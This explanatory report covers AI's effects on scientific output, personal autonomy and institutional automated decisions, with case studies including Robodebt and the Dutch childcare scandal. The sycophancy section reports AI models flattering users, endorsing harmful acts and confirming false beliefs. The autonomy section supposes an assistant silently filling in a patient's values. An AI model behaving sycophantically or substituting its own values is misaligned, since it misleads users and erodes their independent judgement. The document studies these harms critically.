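Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it went on to lead a project 1.37 years sooner. But AI papers covered a narrower range of subjects. Hao and colleagues measured this with software that represents each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, placing papers on similar subjects close together. The typical spread of points was 4.63% smaller in samples of AI papers than in samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited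 each other 22% less than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that scientists were concentrating on popular problems without engaging with one another. The researchers' best explanation is that scientists use AI where data are plentiful.

The 4.63% is the difference in topic coverage between AI papers and other papers, not a decline across science as a whole. AI papers make up less than 1% of the total, so they could narrow science noticeably only by drawing scientists away from other work, which this comparison can't show. Papers that share a method also share vocabulary, and that alone might place them closer together. Still, the difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields, so it's unlikely to be due to chance.

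The career figures need similar caution. Hao and colleagues counted scientists as AI users if they had published at least one paper using AI, so scientists who wrote more papers had more chances to qualify. The team still found an advantage for AI users when comparing scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish that AI use caused it.

Their figures on team size may matter more for future skills. AI papers had an average of 1.99 junior scientists (those who had not yet led a project), compared with 2.89 for other papers. The number of established scientists differed much less, at 3.58 for AI papers and 4.01 for others. If AI is taking over the routine work that juniors used to learn from, fewer people will later be able to judge its results. But AI may also just be more popular in areas where teams were always small.

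Kusumegi and colleagues found that scientists cited a broader range of work after adopting LLMs. They were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four and a half months newer and had slightly fewer citations. AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) notes that the team counted only references it could confirm as real and is studying invented ones separately.

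Both findings could be true. Hao and colleagues measured which subjects scientists work on, mostly in the years before LLMs, while Kusumegi and colleagues measured what scientists read and cite. A biologist might find an obscure monograph through a chatbot and still choose the research question with the most data. Neither team tested how well scientists understand their subjects, so the second half of Messeri and Crockett's prediction remains open.

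### 722 manuscripts and too few readers

More papers help only if people can tell which ones are sound. Requarth, in *AI won't fix a broken system*, repeats a comparison between speeding up science with AI and widening a motorway when the hold-up is at the tollbooth. For results that AI produces, the hold-up is often in checking them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), which presents the company's attempts at ten research-level problems, states that the correctness of such attempts is hard to establish without expert review.

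IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that in October the company published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given its unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and selected the results it judged significant. The average result took computing power equal to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If a specialist needed just one week per manuscript, checking them all would take one person about 15 years.

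OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company revised another 14 to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found them, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. At the end of November, Infobae still counted three withdrawn papers.

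People have found fatal errors in three of the 722 papers, or 0.4%, but the true share could be much higher. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the papers to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Finding them will be slow because some of the papers are barely readable. A senior colleague of Lee's tried to read the one on a favourite problem of his and said that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. Others were more positive. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at were better at citing other authors, and Michael Douglas of Harvard spoke of a new era for mathematics. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data rather than polished papers.

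Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Without them, nobody can work out how reliable the model is. OpenAI told reporters that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, but it did not release the prompts. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose their prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating the single-prompt claim as unverified until other people can use the model and replicate the results.

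OpenAI changed its approach for its next release, in late October. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that it asked groups of outside experts to explain the computer science and physics results, and let them take the academic credit for their explanations. One result is a 1,147-page proof about Yang-Mills theory, which underpins much of modern physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it. Withholding the proof spares other mathematicians another flood of unchecked papers, but prevents them from checking it themselves.

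### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

About 42% of the main results in the October collection came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A person or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from earlier steps, from theorems it has already checked, or from axioms, the basic assumptions of mathematics. The program rejects the proof if any step fails, so a sign error that broke the argument would not get through. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds, which makes the check particularly useful for proofs written by AI.

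Lean's guarantee covers only the statement written in the code. Suppose a theorem mistakenly begins "for every whole number that is both even and odd". No such number exists, so any conclusion follows, and Lean will accept a theorem that is valid but worthless. A person must therefore check that the definitions and the final statement mean what mathematicians think they mean. That is usually far less work than reading hundreds of pages of proof.

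Lean also can't check whether a result is new or properly credits earlier work. OpenAI had announced an earlier batch of results in August 2026, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results incorporated ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

A valid Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the paper published alongside it is right. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. It released a written proof that solutions can break down, together with a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that they do not match. At one step, the inequality in the written proof is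 stronger than the one in the Lean code it cites. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

If Hansen is right, mathematicians have a correct answer to the question, but the proof they can trust is in computer code, and the explanation written for people may contain a mistake. This comes close to what Messeri and Crockett predicted. The situation may be temporary, because mathematicians can study the code and write a better explanation. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the advisory panel called the October release the start of a process and said that people still need time to understand the work and fit it into existing knowledge.

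### Results that no program can check

Laboratory science has no equivalent of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Mathematicians derive their results from agreed axioms, but a biologist's conclusion also depends on facts about the world, such as whether the sample was clean and whether the mice were typical. A program can recalculate the statistics, but it can't detect from the paper that someone mislabelled a test tube. To catch that kind of error, somebody has to repeat the experiment, which may take as long as it did the first time.

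Some researchers have proposed using AI to predict from a paper's wording whether its results would replicate. Crockett, who helped write a response to one such study, considered the idea technically implausible. Even if it worked, it would only help scientists choose which experiments to repeat.

Research on AI should be easier to automate, because its experiments are computer programs. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave research questions from two unpublished papers to AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with software tools. The agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and these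 researchers may have preferred their own approach. But they knew the questions thoroughly, and most research by AI will not be read by someone who knows its question that well.

Even repeating an experiment successfully doesn't show whose idea it was. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*). Two mathematicians made a more serious complaint about the Navier-Stokes proof. They alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

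Who deserves credit for the enzymes matters to dependence, because it indicates how much of the discovery people could have made without AI. If the four years of work in Copenhagen were decisive, Claude may only have produced the result sooner, and a laboratory that lost access to Claude would work more slowly but could still make such discoveries.

### AI research at AI companies

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work.

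The 26% figure comes from Anthropic, which notes that its own models made the ratings. If those models rate Claude's contribution generously, the figure is too high. It doesn't necessarily conflict with the failures that Kirgis and colleagues found, because a company's research includes many well-defined tasks, such as making a program run faster, where improvement is easy to check. The open-ended questions in their study required judgement about what counts as a good answer.

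Anthropic could measure how much its researchers depend on Claude by taking it away from a few teams for a month and comparing their results with other teams' results. Checking the 26% figure would be easier. Outside experts could rate a sample of the same projects without seeing the models' ratings, as the twelve experts did for Hao and colleagues.

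## What happens to personal autonomy when AI makes everyday choices?

An outside expert can check whether an AI system has made a program run faster, but not whether a chatbot was right to tell someone to forgive her brother, because that depends partly on what she cares about. The chatbot might also improve her decisions while leaving her with less say over her own life. Comparing her performance with and without the chatbot wouldn't reveal this, so autonomy has to be tested separately.

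### Competence, authenticity and independence

Philosophers disagree about what makes a person autonomous, but three conditions recur in their accounts.

*Competence* is the ability to understand the options, reason about them and carry out a decision. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz includes suitable mental abilities and an adequate range of options among the requirements of an autonomous life. AI can increase a tenant's competence by explaining her contract or pointing out a right she had missed. It can also reduce it if she stops reading contracts and forgets how, or if the AI shows her only two of her five options.

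*Authenticity* means that a person, on reflection, accepts the values behind a choice as their own. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt describes an addict who wants a drug but wishes he did not, so when he takes it, he acts on a desire he does not endorse. Gerald Dworkin's *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) similarly defines autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept or change them. Someone who wants to drink less can tell an AI shopping assistant to leave wine out of the weekly order, so that a passing wish does not override their considered aim. An assistant that learned only from their past orders would keep buying wine.

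*Independence* is freedom from another's arbitrary power. Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave whose master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. AI can reduce such power, for example by showing an employee without a lawyer that her boss's threat has no legal basis. It can also create such power if she comes to depend on an AI adviser that a company can change, reprice or withdraw without asking her.

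### A driver, a patient and a perfect adviser

A driver who follows a navigation app has chosen her destination and usually just wants to get there quickly. She may lose the ability to find her own way, but *Who's in Charge?* treats the loss of a skill as disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is its example of a loss that isn't disempowering. By that standard the driver loses little. She would lose more if the app ranked routes by time and she never found out about a coast road she would have preferred. Her independence is hardly at risk while she can ignore the app, switch to a rival or follow the road signs.

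A patient might tell an AI assistant that she wants to stay active, even if that shortens her life, and let it choose her treatments. When she is exhausted or in pain, the assistant may follow her values more faithfully than she could herself. But stated values rarely settle a choice. One drug might give her two good years, and another five years of constant tiredness with enough strength for short walks. To choose between them, the assistant has to decide how much activity is worth a year of life, which she never told it and may not know herself until she faces the choice. Delegation helps her live by her own values here if the assistant asks her when her instructions run out. If it fills the gap without telling her, her treatment will rest partly on values that are not hers.

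The hardest case is a person whose adviser is always right but cannot be questioned, and tells her which job to take and whom to trust without giving reasons. Raz's view of authority can be used to defend following it, since he thinks an authority is legitimate when people act better on the reasons that apply to them by following it than by judging for themselves. She would base each decision on the adviser's record, which she can examine even though she can't examine the advice. But in later work Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, and marriage is a plausible example.

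The user's independence depends on whether she can refuse the AI's advice. If she can, she lacks only an explanation for it. If she can't, she is in the position of a slave with a kind master, however good the advice is. A real user would also know only that the AI had been right so far, and to notice that it had started making mistakes, she would need the judgement she had stopped using.

### The argument that routine delegation erodes autonomy

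The concern about everyday delegation is that many sensible decisions to delegate could add up to a loss that nobody chose. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People keep and improve their judgement by using it.
2. Someone who routinely lets AI choose for her uses her judgement less.
3. As her judgement weakens, delegating becomes more attractive and the AI's mistakes become harder to notice, so she delegates more.
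4. The AI's choices do not reliably follow the values she would endorse on reflection.
5. Routine delegation therefore leaves her less able to direct her life, and leaves more of it to choices that are not really hers.

The idea that judgement needs exercise is much older than AI. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill compared people's mental and moral powers to muscles and criticised people who let custom choose for them. Ibrahim and colleagues describe something like the spiral in the third premise, in which people who lose skill and motivation also become worse at judging how far to trust the AI.

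One weakness of the argument is that it treats judgement as a single skill. If choosing dinner and choosing a husband draw on different abilities, someone can let AI choose every dinner without getting worse at choosing a husband. The argument is stronger for everyday choices that resemble important ones, such as how to answer a hurt friend. It also doesn't establish how large the loss of judgement would be, which experiments would need to measure.

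### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, describe the trials with 1,222 participants in which unaided performance fell after people used an AI assistant. In the first of three experiments, participants recruited online worked on 15 fraction problems. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The solutions were already loaded, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning for the last three problems. The other group worked without AI throughout. Everyone could skip problems, and pay did not depend on the results.

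The second experiment repeated this with improvements, and the third used reading comprehension questions. The table shows the results for the final three problems, when nobody had AI.

| Experiment | Solved, AI removed | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, AI removed | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
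| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers dropped people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with the assistant could pass this test by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before the assistant appeared. The gap in problems solved shrank to 6 points, or 0.2 standard deviations, about half the size of the effect in the other two experiments. The gap in skipping could be due to chance.

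In the second experiment, 61% of assistant users said they mainly asked for answers. They later solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%. People chose their own approach, as the programmers in Anthropic's trial did, so the hints may not explain the difference.

These experiments support the premise that people get less practice when AI does the work. The people without AI had just worked through a dozen problems themselves, so practice probably explains some of their advantage, and the AI group may not have lost any ability. The experiments are weaker evidence about autonomy, because skipping a fraction problem in an online survey with fixed pay carries no penalty, and someone who does so may still think hard about whether to move house. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how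 long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. If that applies to personal decisions too, people might stop deliberating sooner, but these experiments didn't test personal decisions.

### How often people hand over their values

*Who's in Charge?*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. They could not see users' real values, so they mainly measured the *potential* for each of these. For example, a user who asks Claude whether her partner is a good person and accepts the verdict counts as having potential for inauthentic value judgements, even if she would have reached the same view alone.

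One Claude model filtered out conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest none, mild, moderate or severe in each category. For actions, moderate meant regularly asking the AI what to do about significant matters, and severe meant handing over many decisions in several areas of life.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but still above one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential for distortion of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

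Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs are rare, but the researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily. If these were spread evenly, someone who started three conversations a day would have nearly one such conversation a year. They are probably concentrated among far fewer people, but the researchers can't tell how many because they could not link conversations by the same user.

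The ratings are also rough. The model's rating was within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale this allows it to call a mild case moderate. Small errors matter a great deal because severe cases are so rare. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about two thirds of the 0.076% would be false alarms. The first filter caused errors in the other direction by dropping about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

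Sometimes the harm was visible in the conversation itself. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted. Many regretted it and felt the words were not theirs. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret taking advice may never go back to tell the chatbot.

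The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average, and so did those in which users had adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average only when users had acted against their values or judgement, probably because these users had noticed that something was wrong. People who rate conversations may not be typical users, but the pattern suggests that users' satisfaction is weak evidence that an adviser respects their autonomy.

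### Sycophancy

One reason people may like such conversations is *sycophancy*, an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users more than the facts justify. It arises partly because companies train models on people's judgements of which replies are better, and people often prefer agreement. *Who's in Charge?* found that in the conversations most likely to distort beliefs, Claude seldom made things up and more often confirmed what the user already believed.

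Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied what they call social sycophancy, in which the model affirms the user as a person. If a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong and the model answers that she did what was right for her, it flatters her while contradicting her. The first version, from October 2025, had two experiments, and Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a third in the version published in *Science* under the same title.

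Before the experiments, the team measured how often 11 AI models endorse what users have done or plan to do. On general requests for advice, human answers did so 39% of the time and the models "48% more" often. This probably means 48 percentage points more, or 87%, but it could mean a relative increase, which would give 58%.

The team also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the community had said yes. The models' answers contradicted that verdict in 51% of cases. KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026) gives the example of someone who left rubbish in a park that had no bins. Commenters said people should take their litter home, but an AI model replied that hanging it on a tree was perfectly reasonable.

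When the models clearly took a side on statements about harmful acts, such as faking a former supervisor's signature, they endorsed 47% of them. But the large majority of replies did not clearly take a side. For a typical model, only about a tenth of all replies were clear endorsements, although some of the others may have endorsed the act implicitly by helping with it.

In the experiments, participants either read an AI reply about an imagined conflict or discussed a real conflict of their own in a live chat. Half were randomly assigned a sycophantic AI, and the other half were assigned a critical one. The table shows how the sycophantic group's answers differed from the critical group's.

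| Experiment | Participants | Felt more in the right | Less willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict | 804 | 62% | 28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% | 21% |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% | 10% |

The live chat is the most realistic of the three and had the smallest effects, about one point and half a point on seven-point scales. Even these may overstate the effect of flattery. The researchers told the critical AI to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable, and they had no comparison group that talked to a balanced AI or to no AI. The gap could come partly from the critical AI making people feel guilty. The conflicts were also deliberately ambiguous, so some participants may have been right not to back down.

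The reply affected participants' judgement just as much when they were told a person had written it. Flattery from a friend can therefore be just as misleading, though a friend is less likely to offer it at any hour on any subject. A neutral tone didn't reduce the effect either. Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, says in ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* that the effect depends on what the AI tells people about their actions.

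Sycophancy is an unusual threat to authenticity because the AI strengthens the user's own first reaction rather than replacing her values with its own. That reaction may be anger, and the AI reinforces it before she has had time to ask whether she endorses it. In the live chats, the sycophantic AI was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or their point of view. Participants nevertheless called it objective and fair about as often as the critical AI, so they may not have realised they needed a second opinion.

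The study's title also claims that sycophancy promotes dependence. Participants in the live chat trusted the sycophantic AI more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. These ratings show an intention to rely on the AI, but the study did not test whether anyone would do worse without it. The team tested the models between March and August 2025, and the rates of sycophancy may have changed since then. ScienceAlert reports that Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their recent work on reducing it.

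### From minutes to years

Participants spent about 10 to 20 minutes on these experiments, whereas the argument about erosion concerns years. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the assistant and acknowledge they don't know whether the effect would last even a few hours.

The long-term harm would depend heavily on how long the effect lasts. Suppose each session with an AI system permanently removed 0.1% of a person's remaining willingness to persist. No experiment of this size could detect a loss that small, but after 1,000 sessions the person would have only about 37% of it left. If each session instead removed 10% but the effect wore off overnight, an experiment would easily detect it, even though the person would lose nothing in the long run. A short experiment therefore can't establish or rule out lasting harm. People might also adapt, for example by learning to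 ask for hints or by discovering that a chatbot always takes their side.

The closest thing to evidence over time comes from *Who's in Charge?*, which includes about a year of rated conversations. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, especially after May 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the highest-risk topics, so a shift in topics can't explain all of the increase. But different people may have been giving ratings by the end, or users may have grown more willing to discuss personal problems, so the study doesn't show that individuals lost their judgement.

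To find out, researchers could recruit people who already ask chatbots for personal advice and ask some of them, chosen at random, to stop for a year. At the end, both groups would work through new dilemmas without AI, and friends who did not know the study's purpose could report how the participants had handled real ones. Many of those asked to stop would probably use chatbots for advice anyway, which would make any effect harder to see.

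### Delegation as an exercise of autonomy

On the opposing view, choosing to delegate is itself an autonomous act. Dworkin argues that a person who wants to live under the discipline of a monastery or an army is not less autonomous for that reason alone. He also questions whether more choice is always better, since every choice takes time and effort. If an AI assistant saves someone 20 minutes a day on meal plans and bills, she gains about 120 hours a year for her children or her work. Making her compare electricity tariffs herself to preserve her autonomy would override her own decision to delegate the task.

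This defence is persuasive for chores, and the data from Claude suggest that much delegation to AI is closer to chores than to moral judgement. It's less persuasive for people who ask a chatbot whether they are good parents. Someone who starts by asking a chatbot to correct a text message and ends up asking it what to feel may never have decided to delegate that much, whereas someone who joins a monastery usually knows its rules and has thought about them beforehand. The defence also depends on people spending the time they save on choices that matter more, which none of these studies measured.

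Delegating decisions to AI can help people most when they have nobody else to ask, such as patients who can't get an appointment. In *Who's in Charge?*, about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe signs of dependence came from people with no working support from family, friends or professionals. The chatbot may have worsened their isolation or been the only help they could get.

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), by Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College, offers some evidence of benefit. The researchers randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to four weeks with a therapy chatbot or to a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the chatbot group. A waiting list is a weak comparison for judging whether a chatbot is as good as a therapist, but a fair one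 for people who would otherwise get no treatment. The researchers had built the chatbot for this purpose and staff monitored its conversations, so a general-purpose chatbot might do worse. Relief from symptoms can restore the competence that autonomy requires in someone too depressed to answer letters or look for work.

### Can the person take the choice back?

If delegation is acceptable because the person chose it, she must be able to change her mind. Mill similarly thought nobody could validly sell himself into slavery, because the sale would destroy the freedom that was supposed to justify it.

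People need more than the right to stop using an AI assistant. The accountants in Finland were free to do their calculations by hand, but had forgotten how. To take back her choices, a user has to know which ones the assistant has been making and have either the skill to make them or someone else to ask. She also has to be able to cope with what she would lose by leaving. For example, an assistant that has dealt with her landlord for three years may hold the only full record of what they agreed.

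Emotional attachment can make it harder to stop using an AI. *Who's in Charge?* examined 4,150 conversations with moderate or severe signs of attachment. Users most often treated the AI as a substitute therapist, and many others treated it as a romantic partner. Some kept files of shared memories so that the AI would have the same personality in the next session, and some were distressed by limits on conversation length. They could close their accounts at any time, but doing so might feel like a bereavement.

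A user who stops delegating decisions to an AI assistant can't always undo what it has already done. For example, she can't unsend a message that ended a friendship. The assistant could ask before any step that is hard to reverse, but this works only if she reads the request, and people who approve dozens of requests a day may stop reading them. It would help to keep requests rare by letting the assistant handle easily reversed tasks, such as reordering groceries, without asking.

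Even careful users have little control over the company behind their AI assistant, which can change the assistant's behaviour from one day to the next. Their best protection is the ability to switch to a competing assistant, along with enough judgement to notice the change. This protection covers only the systems they choose for themselves. A loan applicant, for example, cannot replace the system her bank uses to assess her.

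## What happens to people when institutions let automated systems decide about them?

When a bank lets software assess loan applications, the consequences fall mainly on the applicants, who had no say in whether to use it. A driver can ignore her navigation app when it sends her the wrong way, but a loan applicant may not know that software scored her, which of her details lowered the score, or whom to ask for a correction. Her protection depends on *contestability*, the practical ability to challenge a decision and get it changed.

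The best-documented cases come from government benefits, because official inquiries later obtained the internal papers.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and demanded repayments from many people who owed nothing. The Department of Human Services wanted to recover benefits it had overpaid since 2010. According to the legal magazine LSJ, the department took each person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with the income the person had declared each fortnight. If the two differed, the person got a letter and had to explain the difference.

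Suppose a student works for half the year, earning A$2,000 a fortnight and claiming no benefit. She then studies for 13 fortnights, earning nothing and receiving a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. In this invented example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$200 a fortnight.

| While she was claiming | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 |
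| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | half of A$800 = A$400 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$100 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,200 |

The student declared everything correctly and still appears to owe A$5,200. Averaging is accurate only for people whose earnings are steady all year. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed the scheme for the later Royal Commission, notes in Austaxpolicy that averaging suits students particularly badly because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. To disprove the debt, she might need payslips from a job she had left years before.

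People noticed the error early. Whiteford warned about it in 2017, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an official overview from APRA, notes that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, three years before the government stopped relying on averaging alone. Some recipients appealed to a tribunal and won. The department cancelled individual debts but kept using the method, and it did not challenge the rulings in court, where a defeat would have bound it in other cases. In November 2019 it conceded a Federal Court case brought by one recipient, Deanna Amato.

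The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that the department's averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* reports that the scheme affected more than 440,000 people and was linked to several suicides. The scheme was supposed to recover A$1.7 billion, but the government cancelled or refunded A$1.76 billion in debts, and damages brought the total cost of redress to about A$2.4 billion.

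Individual accountability has been harder to establish. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) examined six people referred by the Royal Commission. *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, an opinion piece in Independent Australia, criticises the NACC for hearing witnesses in private and all but exonerating former minister Scott Morrison and a former department head.

Robodebt was simple automation that used no AI, and anyone with a calculator could find its mistake. But institutions can use AI results the same way the department used this one. It treated a calculation as evidence of debt, applied it to hundreds of thousands of people and left them to disprove it. If the calculation had come from a model that weighed dozens of factors, they could not even have redone it.

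### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration used a model that learned from data, though much of the harm came from rules that people had written. Since 2005 it has paid parents a childcare allowance in advance, covering up to 96% of the cost for those on low incomes. The Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), describes how the cabinet rejected a hardship clause for exceptional cases because it thought the benefits office had so many payments to handle that it should run like a machine.

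Under the office's "all or nothing" approach, a small error could cost a parent the whole allowance. Suppose her childcare costs €10,000 a year, the allowance covers €9,600 and she should pay the other €400. If she paid only €300, the office could reclaim all €9,600. If it also labelled her malicious or grossly negligent, she could not get a personal repayment plan and had to repay €400 a month for two years. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the office applied this label automatically to parents it had flagged as fraudsters if they owed more than €3,000.

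The office began using the model in 2013, when politicians were demanding action after a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to collect other benefits. The model learned from correct and incorrect past applications and scored new ones for the risk of error. Dutch citizenship was one of its several dozen indicators, and applicants without it got higher scores. The office suspended payments to parents with high scores, and an official checked their files. But the official could not see what had produced the score, and parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. The office also had a financial reason to find errors, because it had received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup that sum each year by cutting incorrect payments.

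The algorithm was not the main cause of the scandal. It helped select which parents came under suspicion, but people set and applied the rules that determined what happened to them next. Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. The parliamentary committee found an unprecedented injustice even though its remit excluded risk profiles based on nationality. Officials had stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected a childcare provider of fraud, and judges upheld the all-or-nothing approach for years.

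Warnings took years to have any effect. In August 2013, ministry officials described full repayment as a very severe penalty. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in 2017, but the responsible state secretary considered this an isolated case until 2019. In October 2019, the country's highest administrative court ended the all-or-nothing approach. The Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the model's use of citizenship had been discriminatory, and the cabinet fell in January 2021.

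NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024) reports that many parents were financially ruined and that authorities removed hundreds of children from their homes. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* describes one family's court case. The state took so much of the mother's wages that she kept €1,359 of a gross monthly salary of about €3,718. She said she had lost her home twice, which the state did not dispute. In November 2026 the court held the state liable to her three children as well, though it noted that the state had rightly reclaimed some of the more than €200,000 in disputed allowance.

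About 69,000 people applied for compensation, and the government recognised more than 43,000 as victims, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). Each recognised victim received at least €30,000. About 19,000 parents had also claimed for further losses, such as a job or a house, but only 3,300 had received that money by March 2026. In September the foundation that handles most of these claims was settling about 300 a month and needed to settle 675 a month to meet the government's end-of-2027 target (Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*).

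The figure of 43,000 may be too high. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton* summarises reporting by the newspaper NRC about a family that received more than €690,000 in compensation, although a court later found that the tax office had not been biased against it. NRC believes that thousands of others may have received compensation wrongly, because the government assumed for years that the office had stopped their payments without warning. Identifying the victims has therefore required investigating individual cases, which the office had once tried to avoid.

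### An algorithm for nursing-home stays

A US lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how many days of nursing-home or rehabilitation care a patient will need after leaving hospital. The tool belongs to UnitedHealth, which runs private plans for people on Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and disabled Americans. The case is unresolved, so most of the damaging claims are still allegations.

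The advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* summarises the complaint, filed in November 2023. Gene Lokken, aged 91, had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his care after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year, until he died. The newsletter also describes internal documents that set a 2023 target for staff to keep stays within 1% of the number of days the AI tool predicted, with possible discipline for those who missed it.

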